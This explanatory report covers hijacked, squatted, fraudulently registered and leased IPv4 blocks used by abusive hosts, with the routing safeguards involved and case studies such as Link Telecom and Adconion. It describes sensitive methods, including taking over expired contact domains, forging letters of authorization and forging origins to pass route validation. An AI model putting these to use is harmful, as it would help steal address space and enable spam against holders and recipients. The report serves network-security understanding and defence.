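# Hijacked and leased IP address space in abusive hosting

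## How a block of internet addresses is registered, authorised and made reachable

An IP address is a number that identifies a machine on the internet, and routers use it to deliver data to that machine. Organisations hold addresses in contiguous blocks, which they can use, sell or rent out. Abusive hosting providers run servers for people who send spam, operate phishing sites or spread malware, and keep those servers online when complaints arrive. They need a steady supply of replacement addresses because other networks refuse traffic from an address once they have linked it to abuse. A provider can hijack a block by announcing it to the internet without permission from its registered holder, or lease one by paying the holder for temporary use.

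Hijacking and leasing are both possible because a block's registration, authorisation and announcement are separate. A registry records who holds the block, the holder decides which network may announce it, and some network, which may not be the one the holder chose, announces it. The three usually agree, but no central system forces them to.

### Blocks, and why they stop at /24

An address in IPv4, the older version of the Internet Protocol and still the one that abusive hosts need most, is 32 bits long and is written as four numbers between 0 and 255. There are 2^32, or 4,294,967,296, possible addresses. A block is written as its first address, followed by a slash and the number of leading bits that all its addresses share. In 203.0.113.0/24, which the internet's standards body reserves for examples, the first 24 bits are fixed and the other eight vary, so the block runs from 203.0.113.0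 to 203.0.113.255 and holds 2^8 = 256 addresses. A /n block holds 2^(32−n) addresses, so a smaller number after the slash means a larger block. A /23 has 512 addresses, a /16 has 65,536 and a /8 has almost 16.8 million. Engineers also call a block a prefix, and they call one prefix "more specific" than another when the first lies inside the second.

A network can divide its own space into smaller blocks, but a /24 is the smallest that other networks will generally carry. This is a convention, mostly due to hardware limits. Core internet routers need an entry for every announced block, often stored in memory that can search all its contents in a single cycle and is among the router's most expensive parts, according to APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026), an annual survey from the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. The routing table had about 1.05 million IPv4 entries in January 2026, and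 84% of them were for /24, /23 and /22 blocks. Operators limit the table's growth by discarding routes for blocks smaller than a /24. Such routes "should not be expected to have working global routing", according to *Filtering Small Prefixes*, a guide from the Dutch operators' group NLNOG.

Some networks accept IPv4 blocks smaller than a /24. *Measuring hyper-specific prefixes in the wild* (APNIC, 2022), by researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, found around 100,000 of these smaller blocks in public routing data at the end of 2021. Most had spread to only a few networks. Some transit networks told the researchers that they now accept blocks as small as a /28. But a /24 remains the practical minimum for anyone who wants to reach mail servers everywhere.

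### Holder, permission and announcement

The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) gave large blocks of addresses to five regional internet registries: AFRINIC for Africa, APNIC for the Asia-Pacific, ARIN for North America, LACNIC for Latin America and the Caribbean, and RIPE NCC for Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia. The registries allocated smaller blocks to internet providers and other organisations, and they publish a record of each holder with contact details. Some blocks are older than the registries, and holders of these legacy blocks often have no contract with any registry.

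The holder of a block gives permission to announce it to an autonomous system (AS), a network that has its own number and sets its own routing policy. About 77,900 ASes appeared in the IPv4 routing table in January 2026. The permission may be a contract, a letter, a database entry or a signed digital statement. If the holder runs its own network, there may be no written permission.

Suppose a company holds 203.0.113.0/24 and leases it to a hosting firm. The hosting firm's network announces the block while the registry record still shows the company as the holder, and this is legitimate. If a stranger announced the same block without permission, the registry record would look the same. The only difference is whether the company gave permission, which is the hardest fact for outsiders to see.

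### From one router to the rest of the world

Networks exchange announcements through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Say that the hosting firm runs AS64496 and pays a transit provider, AS64500, to connect it to the rest of the internet. (Both numbers, like the block, come from ranges set aside for examples.) The announcement then travels like this:

1. The hosting firm's router sends its transit provider a message that it can reach 203.0.113.0/24. The message carries a path, which so far consists of one number, 64496. This is the origin.
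2. The provider's router compares the message with a filter, a list of the blocks that the provider has agreed to accept from this customer. If the block isn't on the list, the router drops the message and the block goes nowhere.
3. If the message passes, the router weighs it against any other routes it has for the same block, selects the best one under the provider's own policy, and stores it.
4. The router sends the route on to its neighbours with the provider's number in front, so that the path now reads 64500 64496.
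5. Each neighbour does the same in turn. A network on another continent ends up with a longer path that finishes in 64496, and it forwards packets for the block to the next network along that path.

When the origin withdraws a route, each router checks its stored announcements for an alternative. If it finds none, it sends a withdrawal to its neighbours. A block can therefore appear across the internet and disappear again without any change to registry records.

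Announcements also spread at internet exchanges, which are shared facilities where many networks connect and swap routes directly. A network usually passes the routes it receives from a peer there only to its own customers, so an exchange makes a block reachable from part of the internet, whereas a transit provider can make it reachable from the whole internet.

BGP does not verify that the origin has a right to the block, as Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Next Hop*. The check therefore depends mostly on the transit provider's filter. The provider has a contract with its customer and can ask for documents proving that right. The operator of a network three steps further on sees only a path of network numbers and has little choice but to rely on someone else having checked.

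### Why the more specific route wins

Routers often hold two routes that cover the same destination address. They use the more specific one, however long its path, a rule called longest-prefix matching. For example, a router will choose a /24 announced by a distant network over a /16 announced by a neighbouring one if both contain the address.

*The Use of maxLength in the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)* (Gilad, Goldberg and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with 192.168.0.0/16, a private range used as an example. The holder announces the whole /16, and another network announces 192.168.0.0/24, a small part of it. A router that receives both routes stores both, because they are routes to different blocks and don't compete for selection. Packets for the 256 addresses in the /24 go to the other network. Packets for the rest of the /16 still go to the holder, who may not notice anything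 for a while.

The best-known example is from February 2008, when Pakistan Telecom announced a smaller block from within YouTube's address space to cut off YouTube for users in Pakistan. Its transit provider passed the announcement on, and for roughly two hours YouTube's traffic from all over the world flowed to Pakistan (IPinfo, *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes*, 2026).

More specific routes make up about 52% of the IPv4 table and are the most reliable way for a network to steer other people's traffic toward it, according to *So am I just excitable?* (Huston, 2025). They are therefore not suspicious in themselves. Under the /24 convention, a hijacker can't announce anything more specific than a /24 and still expect worldwide reach. If a holder already announces its space as /24s, the hijacker has to announce the same /24, and each network then picks between the two routes by its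 own policy and the length of the paths. If the holder announces nothing, the hijacker's route has no competitor, which is a large part of the appeal of abandoned blocks.

### What each safeguard checks

The registry record shows only who the registry gave a block to, and it doesn't control any router. It may also be out of date, because a company can go bankrupt, change its name or forget that it has addresses, and the old entry stays in the database until somebody corrects it.

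A letter of authorization is a document in which the holder permits a named network to announce the block. Some transit providers ask for one before they accept a customer's announcement, especially in the Asia-Pacific region, according to the networking blog quantum5.ca. For rented space the letter has to come from the lessor. What a letter proves depends on the person who reads it. Nothing in the document connects it to the registry record, so the provider has to look up the holder and contact it independently, and a provider that skips this has checked only that a letter exists. (Forgers have taken advantage.)

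Routing registries replace the letter with a database entry, called a route object, that pairs a block with the AS that is to originate it. Providers turn these entries into filters automatically. In *BGP Operations and Security*, Durand, Pepelnjak and Doering (2015) describe a script that starts from the customer's published list of networks, expands any lists nested inside it, collects the blocks on record for every network it finds, and writes the result into the router. They advise operators to consider refreshing the filters every day. Some exchanges and cloud companies also will only connect to networks that have route objects.

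The quality of the filter depends on which database the script reads. *IRRegularities in the Internet Routing Registry* (Du, Izhikevich and colleagues, 2023) counted 18 working databases in May 2023. The five regional registries run their own databases and compare new entries with their records of who holds what. Companies and other institutions run most of the rest and don't make that comparison. The largest database, RADB, is in this unchecked group and has 1.43 million route objects covering about half of the IPv4 address space. An entry there shows only that somebody with an account wanted the block to pass filters. Du and colleagues found that these databases were still the most popular basis for filtering routes, ahead of more secure alternatives.

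The main alternative is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), in which the regional registries issue digital certificates for the blocks in their records. Whoever has the certificate for a block can sign a Route Origin Authorization (ROA). The ROA contains the block, the number of the AS that may originate it and, optionally, a maximum length, which limits how finely that AS may split the block. For example, a ROA for a /16 with a maximum length of 24 permits the /16 and every smaller piece of it down to a /24. Without a maximum length, the ROA permits only the exact block.

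Other networks use these statements for route origin validation. Software fetches all published ROAs, verifies the signatures and passes the contents to the routers. A ROA covers a route if the announced block equals the ROA's block or lies inside it. It matches the route if, in addition, the origin is the same and the announced block is no longer than the maximum. A route is valid if at least one ROA matches it, invalid if some ROA covers it and none matches, and "not found" (or "unknown") if none covers it. With a single ROA for 203.0.113.0/24, naming AS64496 and a maximum length of 24, the results are these:

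| Announced block | Origin | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 203.0.113.0/24 | AS64496 | Valid | Block, origin and length all match |
| 203.0.113.0/24 | AS64511 | Invalid | Wrong origin |
| 203.0.113.0/25 | AS64496 | Invalid | Longer than the maximum |
| 198.51.100.0/24 | AS64511 | Not found | No ROA covers this block |

A holder who wants nobody to announce a block can sign a ROA for AS0, a number that no network has. Every announcement of the block is then invalid, so this is an obvious way to protect unused space.

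Origin validation still has a large gap because it compares the origin number in an announcement with the ROA but cannot establish that the route really began there. A hijacker can put the authorised number at the end of the path and pose as that network's neighbour. Gilad and colleagues show how a generous maximum length makes this worse. If a ROA permits /24s that the holder never announces, a forged route to one of them is valid and faces no competing announcement of that /24. In measurements from June 2017, 12% of the blocks in ROAs had a maximum length beyond the block's own, and 84% of those were open to this attack. With a tight ROA, the forger has to announce the same block as the holder, with a path one step longer, and so attracts less traffic, but this protection is lost if the holder isn't announcing the block at all.

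Better ROAs cannot prevent all abuse, because the right to sign them follows the registry record. Someone who takes over a registration can sign a ROA for the block, and a lessor can sign one for a tenant who goes on to send spam. In both cases the announcement is valid under RPKI, which was built to stop strangers from announcing a block and contains no information about how a customer behaves.

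### What networks do with the result, and how far coverage has come

Each network decides for itself whether to reject an invalid route, use it only as a last resort, or ignore the validation result. Durand and colleagues recommend rejection, but operators had reasonable grounds to hesitate, since most invalid routes result from clerical errors. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Right the Ship*, followed the global routing table for 17 months from July 2023 and found about 5% of routes invalid on a typical day. They judged at least 91% of those harmless, for example because the announcing network and the authorised one belonged to the same organisation. Rejecting every invalid route on one day in October 2023 would have left about 23,400 address blocks unreachable.

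Enough networks now reject invalid announcements that most barely spread. In September 2026, IPinfo, a company that sells data about IP addresses, counted how many of the routers that feed public route collectors could see each block. A typical valid block was visible to 596 routers, and a typical invalid block was visible to two. Some invalid announcements still attract traffic. Between April and July 2026, Tian and colleagues traced the paths of traffic from 1,811 networks over IPv6, the successor to IPv4. Where an invalid route had no legitimate alternative, about a quarter of the traces went only toward the invalid origin. Where an alternative existed, fewer than 10% did. Invalid routes with an innocent operational explanation spread much further than unexplained ones, so a hijacker would probably attract less traffic than these averages suggest.

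ROA coverage has grown fast. In February 2026, 60.3% of IPv4 routes were valid, 37.7% had no ROA and 2.0% were invalid, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). By the middle of the year, 65.58% of IPv4 prefixes had a ROA, according to a count by the transit company Hurricane Electric cited in Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*. IPinfo put coverage at 70.3% of all routed prefixes in late September, up from 54.0% a year earlier, though this seems to combine IPv4 and IPv6. Its IPv4 figure, counted by addresses, is 65.0%. Coverage for IPv4 is therefore roughly two thirds, and figures of around 55% are about a year old.

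Much of the jump came from China, where the national registry began publishing ROAs in bulk in April 2026. Coverage there rose from 4% to 81% by July, according to *China Rolls out the ROAs* by the network-monitoring company Kentik.

The remaining third of blocks, those without a ROA, matters more for hijacking than the headline number does. A route to such a block can't be classed as invalid, whoever announces it, and in IPinfo's data these blocks were visible to 595 collector feeds, one fewer than valid blocks. Networks can't reject them without losing a third of the internet. An operator on the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG, 2026) thought that step was years away and would need coverage above 95%. All these percentages count only announced blocks, so an idle block doesn't enter the statistics until it appears in the routing table, by which time a hijacker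 may control it.

### Blocklists and the shortage of addresses

A blocklist is a published list of addresses or networks linked to abuse. A mail server that uses one looks up the address of each machine that connects to it, often before accepting any of the message, and rejects those on the list. A spammer can't avoid this by forging the source address on its packets, because delivering mail takes a two-way exchange and the routing system wouldn't send the server's replies to the spammer. The spammer therefore needs addresses that lead back to its own machines, which means addresses in a block that some network is announcing.

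List operators may extend a listing from one address to the surrounding /24, or to everything the network announces, when abuse continues from nearby addresses. A host can lose the use of 256 addresses at once, including any assigned to honest customers. Abusive senders value a block with no record of abuse because its mail gets through until list operators add it.

Networks used to get new IPv4 blocks from the registries. IANA handed out the last of its free pool on 3 February 2011. The *IPv4 Address Report* (2026) dates the exhaustion of APNIC's pool to April 2011, RIPE NCC's to 2012, LACNIC's to 2014 and ARIN's to 2015. In August 2026, about 3 million addresses remained at APNIC and about 650,000 at AFRINIC. But according to APNIC's *IP addresses through 2025* (2026), the old system of allocating addresses on request was effectively over by the end of 2021. Growing networks have since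 coped by putting many devices behind one shared address and by trading existing addresses, as CircleID's *The Internet's Address Crisis* (2026) describes. All five registries permit transfers, and addresses can now be bought or rented at a market price.

IPv6 has no such shortage because its addresses are 128 bits long. The Max Planck researchers called a new IPv6 block "very cheap and easy" to obtain compared with IPv4. But a machine with only an IPv6 address cannot reach a server with only an IPv4 address unless something between them translates, and many mail servers and websites still have only IPv4. A spammer who wants to reach all of them needs IPv4 addresses, and has to get them from someone who already holds them.

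## What counts as a hijack, and what only looks like one

People who want addresses for abuse can hijack a block, lease one, or get the registry record changed so that they become the registered holder. These routes differ in whether the registered holder consented to the announcement and whether the registration itself is fraudulent.

| Route | Did the registered holder consent? | Is the registration honest? |
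|---|---|---|
| Hijack | No | Yes |
| Squatting (a hijack of a block that its holder is not announcing) | No | Yes, though often out of date |
| Registration fraud | Yes, but the holder on record is the fraudster | No, an outsider deceived the registry |
| Insider misappropriation | Yes, but the holder on record got the block through a dishonest insider | No, someone at the registry falsified the record |
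| Lease | Yes | Yes |

With registration fraud and insider misappropriation, a transit provider can look up the listed holder, ask for permission and get it, because the person who answers is the one who benefits from the theft. The victim is the rightful holder, whose name is no longer in the record.

*Resource Hijacking is a RIPE Policy Violation* (2019), a policy proposal to the RIPE NCC community, also made consent the test, defining a hijack as "announcing a prefix to another network without the resource holder's consent". A similar African proposal, summarised in AFRINIC's *STAFF ASSESSMENT* (2019), added leasing or selling other people's addresses without their consent. That would cover someone who rents out stolen space but never announces it.

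Whether an announcement is a hijack does not depend on abuse or motive. A tenant who sends spam from a leased block has not hijacked it. An engineer who mistypes a block and announces someone else's addresses has hijacked them, even if by accident. Mattia Rossi suggested this usage in a mailing-list debate preserved in a reply by Herrin (2015), *bad announcement taxonomy*. He wanted "hijack" to describe the result, with "malicious" or "accidental" added where the motive mattered.

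### Squatting

In November 2014 the anti-spam investigator Ronald Guilmette was pursuing a network whose routes all appeared to be bogus. In *Hijack Factory* (2014), a post to RIPE's anti-abuse mailing list, he changed his term for this from hijacking to "IP squatting", because nobody else was routing the space. *ARTEMIS* (2018), a paper on a system for detecting hijacks, makes the same distinction and defines squatting as announcing a block that someone else holds but does not currently announce.

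Hijacking a block in use cuts off service to the holder's customers, who complain, but squatting on an idle block disconnects no working server, and the holder may not find out for months. Because of this, Guilmette thought squatting could not be prosecuted. As far as he knew, it broke no law in the United States or the European Union, and the only likely charge was fraud, if the squatter had given RIPE NCC false documents. Squatting harms the people who receive the spam, and later the holder, who may find the block on blocklists when trying to use or sell it.

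It can also fall on a customer. A spammer who had used some of the space told a journalist that he had simply contracted for it with another party. Guilmette supposed this was most probably the company behind the bogus routes. If so, the spammer had paid for space that the company had no right to rent out.

Squatting is also harder to detect, because many detectors look for a block that two networks originate at the same time, and a squatted block has only one origin. To catch it, an investigator has to compare the new route with the block's history or registration, and then find out whether the holder has decided to start using the block.

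### Consent that outsiders can't see

Announcing another network's address block with the holder's consent isn't a hijack, though it can look like one in the routing table. Companies that protect customers from denial-of-service attacks do this. In such an attack, the attacker floods a network with so much traffic that it stops working. The protection company announces the customer's block so that the traffic flows to it instead, then discards the attack traffic and sends the rest on to the customer, often through a tunnel. Krebs on Security, a security news site, describes how one such company, Prolexic, did this with the customer's permission. Doug Madory, a routing analyst then at the internet-performance company Dyn, told the site that Prolexic had "practically invented" the use of BGP hijacks for defence.

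Another protection company, BackConnect, did the same thing without consent. On 7 September 2016 it began announcing 82.118.233.0/24, a block of the Bulgarian host Verdina used by vDOS, a service that sold denial-of-service attacks. *BackConnect's Suspicious BGP Hijacks* (Madory, 2016) found that more than half of the networks sharing routes with Dyn accepted the announcement for about 50 minutes. A test from an Amazon data centre in Virginia reached Sofia the day before the hijack and Los Angeles during it. BackConnect's chief executive confirmed the announcement and called it defensive. Even if it was, it still counts as a hijack because the holder had not consented.

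A much larger case turned out the other way. On 20 January 2021, minutes before Donald Trump's first term as US president ended, AS8003 began to announce the US Department of Defense's idle address space. The company behind it worked from a shared office above a Florida bank, according to OPB's *The big Pentagon internet mystery now partially solved* (2021). By mid-April it was announcing 175 million addresses, more than any network had before. Madory (2021) notes in *The Mystery of AS8003* that the network number had belonged to a long-dormant email marketing firm.

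The Department of Defense had authorised the announcements, even though they involved idle space, a revived network number and an obscure company, all of which an investigator would expect of squatting. In April the department told reporters that the announcements were part of a pilot project to "assess, evaluate and prevent unauthorized use" of its addresses. Suspicion had lasted until then, although the routing data had been public from the first day. Kentik (2021) reported that all but one of the 765 blocks moved to the department's own network in September.

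### Stolen or rented: the Bulgarian case

*Malicious BGP Hijacks: Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Vervier, Jacquemart and colleagues, 2014) presents a system for finding deliberate hijacks by spammers. The system looked for blocks with two origins at once, then checked them against spam traps, blocklists, traces of network paths and traffic records from Munich's academic network. In February 2013 the routing alerts covered 2,331 blocks. The paper examines one Bulgarian incident in depth and gives the parties invented names.

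Alice, an internet provider, had announced a /16 since 2008. On 4 December 2012 Mallory, a hosting company that left almost no trace on the web, began to announce nine /24s within it through a different transit provider. Spam followed at once. Spam traps caught up to 80 messages on some days, and many of the blocks had around 100 blocklisted addresses. The researchers extracted 118 domain names from the messages. Of these, 89 led to servers inside Mallory's blocks, and all 89 had been registered at about the time the announcements began. None of the spam matched a known botnet, which suggested that the spammers had set up the machines themselves.

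On 3 February 2013 another company, Bob, began announcing five of the nine blocks with Alice as its transit provider. Within hours Mallory withdrew all nine, and the spam stopped. The overlap between Bob's and Mallory's announcements set off the alarm, two months after the abuse began. By the standards of earlier research, this was a malicious hijack.

The researchers went through more than a year of archived route objects. Alice's account in RIPE's database had maintained entries authorising Mallory, the first dating from the day of Mallory's first announcement. The later entries matched the handover to Bob. The researchers also contacted Mallory's transit provider, which said that Mallory had asked to announce *rented* blocks and that it had cancelled Mallory's contract after complaints.

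Vervier and colleagues did not decide whether this was a hijack or the abuse of rented space. The transit provider was only repeating its customer's claim, so its account is weak evidence of a lease. The route objects are stronger evidence, although someone could have broken into Alice's account, since in 2011, 86% of the accounts that maintained entries in that database had only password protection. A lease is the simpler explanation because an intruder would have had to update the entries again for Bob, a real business that Alice was serving.

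### When consent runs out

Permission to announce address space can also end while the announcement continues. In January 2012, Kelvin Williams, an engineer at the American provider Altus, asked other operators for help in *Hijacked Network Ranges* (Williams, 2012) after spending more than 12 hours trying to get a network's announcements filtered. The network was announcing /24s from inside three of Altus's /20 blocks. Routers prefer the more specific route, so Altus's customers were losing service.

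According to Williams (2012), in *Unauthorized BGP Announcements (follow up to Hijacked Networks)*, the culprit was a former customer of Altus. After Altus terminated the agreement, the customer forged a letter of authorization and resumed using the space, including addresses the agreement had never covered. When Williams complained to a company hosting the customer, it referred him to the customer's lawyer. Altus began announcing /24s itself to win back some of the traffic.

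If Williams's account is right, this was a hijack once the agreement ended, even for blocks that the customer had previously announced lawfully. The routing table doesn't change when an agreement ends. A customer may also dispute the termination, in which case whether the holder consented depends on a contract that transit providers haven't seen. A holder that uses RPKI now has a partial remedy, because it can remove the former customer from the ROA without anyone's cooperation.

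### Lawful announcements that fail validation

Holders often forget to update ROAs, which makes lawful tenants look like hijackers. In July 2023 AS49870 was announcing 45.67.13.0/24, a block leased through a broker, but the announcement was invalid because the ROA still named a previous tenant, AS51722. An announcement from AS51722 would have been valid even if it no longer had permission to use the block.

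The example comes from *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes*, a study by Li, Wan and Chung presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026. The number of invalid blocks in the routing table fell only from 7,989 to 6,802 between January 2023 and July 2024. It was 7,043 on the day in June 2024 when the researchers tested whether the blocks were reachable. Over the 18 months they counted 42,654 different invalid blocks. Earlier methods could explain 83.1% of these as mistakes, such as a ROA that named another network of the same organisation, which left 7,209 unexplained.

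Leasing accounted for 35.5% of the unexplained blocks. In another 30.1%, a provider announced a customer's block under its own number, as protection companies do, and 6.3% involved both arrangements. After adding some smaller causes, the researchers attributed 96.9% of all invalid blocks to misconfiguration.

Leases cause trouble because the lessor keeps control of the ROA. To change it, the tenant has to ask the broker, who then has to ask the lessor, usually by hand. Li and colleagues questioned eight large internet providers and eight leasing brokers. None of the providers automatically and continuously compared ROAs with live announcements. At three of them, the routing team sometimes announced a customer's block before the address team had updated the ROA. Five brokers aimed to get a ROA changed within 48 hours, and the other three within 24.

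The researchers inferred the 96.9% from patterns because they had no access to the contracts. They treated a network as a probable lessor or hidden transit provider if it had at least five apparent customers with valid announcements. They acknowledge that a hijacker who picked a leased block could therefore be mistaken for a careless tenant. But their method attributed none of the 208 invalid blocks announced by known hijackers to leasing or hidden transit.

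The researchers also examined 5,010 blocks that two public detection systems had flagged as hijacked but that their own method classed as mistakes. About 65% of these had valid ROAs within nine months, compared with 1.2% of the other flagged blocks. The researchers then emailed the holders of blocks in the first group that were still uncorrected. All 174 organisations that replied confirmed a misconfiguration. (The abstract gives 294 confirmed blocks, the main text 349.) But only about one in six delivered emails got an answer, and the holder of an abandoned block is unlikely to reply.

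### What routing data can show about intent

Public routing data shows when a block appeared, how long it stayed, which networks carried it and whether the holder was announcing it too. The origin listed in that data may be false, because an attacker can name the victim's own network as the origin. *Is Crunching Public Data the Right Approach to Detect BGP Hijacks?* (2025) calls this a forged-origin hijack. Madory found BackConnect doing this in February 2016 with addresses of Staminus, another protection company. An invented path is better evidence of intent than a wrong origin, because it is harder to produce by accident.

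The 2019 RIPE proposal was based on the view that experts could tell deliberate hijacks from accidents by their duration, recurrence, size and possible goals. A block that closely resembled one of the announcing network's own would suggest a typing error. RIPE NCC replied that only a limited number of events would offer clear evidence of a deliberate hijack, and that experts would often have to rely on assumptions. Its board objected to the legal liability.

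On the mailing list, the network operator Jacob Slater argued that a copy of the routing table isn't enough to tell whether an announcement was a hijack. Carlos Friaças (2019), defending the proposal, answered that it was meant for evident cases and that a handful of events shouldn't justify an investigation. The proposers withdrew the proposal in October 2019 because they couldn't resolve the liability concerns, according to *2019-03 Policy Proposal Withdrawn (Resource Hijacking is a RIPE Policy Violation)* (Schmidt, 2019).

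Slater was right about single events, as the AS8003 case later showed. Friaças had a point about persistence. Few innocent explanations remain when a network announces blocks of many unrelated holders year after year, although classifiers built on that pattern still flag some innocent networks. Establishing whether a particular holder consented requires asking the holder or checking its contracts, and there may be nobody to ask if the holder went out of business years ago.

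## Taking over dormant and legacy address blocks

Squatters look for blocks whose holders have disappeared or stopped paying attention. *The Abandoned Side of the Internet* (Schlamp, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2014) reports that a hijack of a block in use rarely lasts more than a few hours, because other operators help the victim. Many holders also use monitoring services that warn them of unexpected announcements. A bankrupt company has no such service and no traffic to lose. Its addresses have usually sent no mail for years, so they are also unlikely to be on a blocklist. In 2015, Vervier and two co-authors examined 64 apparent hijacks by spammers and found that the holders had not been announcing any of the blocks.

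Legacy blocks are especially likely to be idle, because early holders often got far more space than they needed. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Routing Defenses Through the Lens of DROP* (Oliver-Dowling, 2022), a master's thesis from the University of Waikato in New Zealand, points out that the university has a block of 65,536 addresses and will never need that many. Many other early holders have since merged, moved or closed.

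### Posing as the holder

A squatter can announce an idle block if the transit provider does not check who holds it. If the provider does check, the squatter has to impersonate the holder. Some impostors deceive only the provider and leave the registry record unchanged, which is still squatting. Others persuade the registry to change the record, which is registration fraud.

Both kinds of impostor benefit from lapsed domain names, because many providers treat control of the email address in the registry record as proof that someone holds the block. When a company closes and stops renewing its domain, somebody else can register it and receive the company's email. Company names also lapse, and Spamhaus' *Network hijacking* (2019), a guide from the organisation behind several widely used blocklists, describes criminals who set up a new corporation under the original holder's name and then tried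 to sell the block.

Spamhaus calculated that a hijacker who paid $3,000 or even $10,000 for an old domain could take over addresses worth well over a million dollars. That overstates the usual gain, since a squatter who only sends spam never sells the block. A seller has to find a buyer who trusts the record, and Spamhaus refuses to delist a stolen block for its new owner.

In an American criminal case, employees of the advertising company Adconion took over more than 500,000 addresses registered to eleven organisations between 2010 and 2014, and sent over 10 billion emails from them. Prosecutors alleged that the employees had looked for inactive blocks or paid others to find them, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2022). The employees used forged letters and email accounts under the registrants' own domain names. The company forfeited $4.9 million in proceeds, according to the IRS's *Spammers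 plead guilty, company forfeits $4.9 million* (2022). That is a little under $10 an address, about what the addresses would have cost to buy at the time.

Three employees pleaded guilty to misdemeanours in June 2022 and agreed to community service and fines of up to $100,000. Their case was the first prosecution under a provision of the CAN-SPAM Act, the American law on commercial email, that covers spam from hijacked addresses. Guilmette's view in 2014 that squatting broke no American law was too pessimistic, at least for squatters who send commercial email.

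Few blocks seem to be open to takeover through an expired domain at any one time. Schlamp, Gustafsson and colleagues compared two and a half years of RIPE database records with domain expiry dates and routing data. In July 2014 they found 65 holders whose contact domain had expired, with 773 /24s and 54 AS numbers between them. But 52 of the 65 had been active within the previous three months, so an expired domain was more often a sign of carelessness than of closure. The other 13 looked abandoned and held the equivalent of 73 /24s, or 18,688 addresses, and seven AS numbers. These counts are a lower bound for one region, because the public data left out most contact details, and more domains expire every week.

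### Link Telecom, 2011

Link Telecom, a Russian internet provider, nearly went bankrupt after the financial crisis. Its contact details in the RIPE database included the domain link-telecom.biz, which expired on 11 March 2011. Six hours later, somebody registered the domain through a service that hid the buyer's name. *A Forensic Case Study on AS Hijacking*, by Schlamp, Carle and Biersack, reconstructs the hijacking that followed.

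On 15 April the American provider Internap began carrying a route to 188.164.0.0/16, one of Link Telecom's idle blocks. By 9 June it was carrying three more, a /16, a /18 and a /19, bringing the total to 155,648 addresses. The attacker did not take the company's other three blocks, including one that Link Telecom was still partly announcing.

All the routes listed Link Telecom's own network, AS31733, as the origin. The only visible change was a new transit provider for AS31733, which is an ordinary event. In May the attacker also hijacked a second network, placed it behind the first and used it to announce a block that no registry had allocated. The researchers interpreted this as a test that wouldn't put the main operation at risk.

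When Internap received a forged letter of authorization from the lapsed domain on 9 June, it had already been carrying the first route for eight weeks, apparently without formal authorization. Link Telecom discovered the announcements in late July, when it was trying to restart its business with a new investor, and complained on 11 August. Link Telecom's engineer, Spirin (2011), wrote in *Prefix hijacking by Michael Lindsay via Internap* that Internap forwarded the letter in reply and then stopped answering. In a message that Ramasubramanian (2011) forwarded to a RIPE mailing list, Spirin wrote that someone using the name Michael Lindsay had told Link Telecom that he had bought the networks from other people and demanded that it withdraw its abuse reports.

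The impersonation kept working because the real owner looked less credible than the impostor. Spirin appealed to the NANOG mailing list on 20 August from a domain that was four days old. Herrin (2011) asked whether anyone there would filter their own customer's routes because of an email from such an address, though he thought Internap should question the customer, given Spamhaus's listings. Servin (2011) said that doing nothing seemed the right decision because the registry data supported it. Spirin understood why Internap had accepted the first letter, since it came from the listed contact, but not why it did nothing once the company had updated the record and explained. By then Internap had two rival claimants and a spam listing, which was surely enough reason to ask its customer for better evidence than an email.

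Link Telecom recovered the blocks mostly by bypassing Internap. On 24 August it began announcing them through its provider in Moscow, and a few days later it added more specific routes, which drew traffic away from the attacker. The old reverse DNS settings pointed to the lost domain, so Link Telecom took back control of those too. Reverse DNS maps an address to a name, and mail servers often use it as a sign of trust. On 25 August Spirin wrote to the five large networks that were carrying Internap's routes. Tinet telephoned him and stopped the route, as he reported on 29 August, and NTT and Cogent filtered the announcements soon afterwards. Telia and Global Crossing had not replied by the end of the month.

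The attacker didn't resist, and the last of the routes disappeared on 3 September, 141 days after the first announcement. Link Telecom still had to ask blocklist operators and mail providers to clear its addresses.

Separate measurements support this account. EURECOM's *D6.2 BGP Analysis Scenario*, a report from a European research project, describes traces from France to an address in AS31733. Until late August, the traces ended after passing through two Internap routers in the United States, which suggested that the supposedly Russian machine was there. Spam traps run by the security company Symantec also received spam from the network.

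Spamhaus listed all the hijacked blocks on 28 July, more than three months after the first announcement. Traffic records from Munich's academic network indicate that the attacker was also hosting services and scanning for vulnerable computers. Somebody used one of the addresses to open a ticket advertising currency-trading software in the researchers' project-management system.

Schlamp, Carle and Biersack concluded that the attacker had chosen the victim carefully, probably with automated tools, because finding such a victim required several sources of data. The six-hour gap is consistent with that conclusion but isn't strong evidence for it, because speculators also register expired domains quickly. The researchers proposed an early-warning system that would alert operators before their contact domain expired, with more urgent warnings for those whose blocks were idle.

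They also pointed out that a ROA naming AS31733 would not have stopped this attack, since the attacker's routes would have matched it. A ROA for AS0 would have helped, but the nearly bankrupt company would have had to think to sign one.

### Legacy space without a contract

Legacy holders without a contract make up a large part of the exposed group. *Legacy Out of Contract*, a 2026 RIPE NCC analysis by Lone, counted about 44 million legacy addresses without a contract in the registry's region in January, in 2,559 blocks held by roughly 1,500 organisations. This was 24% of the region's legacy space, down from 96% in 2014.

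Lone searched routing data from January 1999 to October 2025 for signs of lasting use. A block counted as routed if at least ten of the networks that feed RIPE NCC's collectors had a route to it and one network had originated it for at least 15 days in total. By this test, 1,610 blocks, with 93% of the addresses, had been routed. The other 949 blocks, with about 3.1 million addresses (some 12,000 /24s), appeared dormant, and none of their addresses answered a ping in early 2025. The actual amount of idle space is higher, because a block that somebody announced for a month years ago and then abandoned still counts as routed.

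Many of the routed blocks also show little sign of use. In 52% of them, no address answered a ping, although networks can switch off replies. But the space hosts 4,759 of the million most popular web domains, so operators can't treat all of it as abandoned.

The evidence suggests that address blocks without a contract are more exposed to theft but no more prone to everyday abuse. Over five years, a hijack-detection system called GRIP recorded suspicious events for 20.6% of the routed blocks without a contract and 4.1% of those with one. Lone also checked Spamhaus's "Don't Route Or Peer" (DROP) list, which covers whole blocks that Spamhaus considers hijacked or under criminal control. It included 1.06% of the routed blocks without a contract and 0.12% of those with one. The DROP figure rests on only 17 blocks, though most of them are /16s. But at least one of the five threat feeds that Lone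 checked flagged 4.6% of the blocks without a contract, compared with 8.5% of the others.

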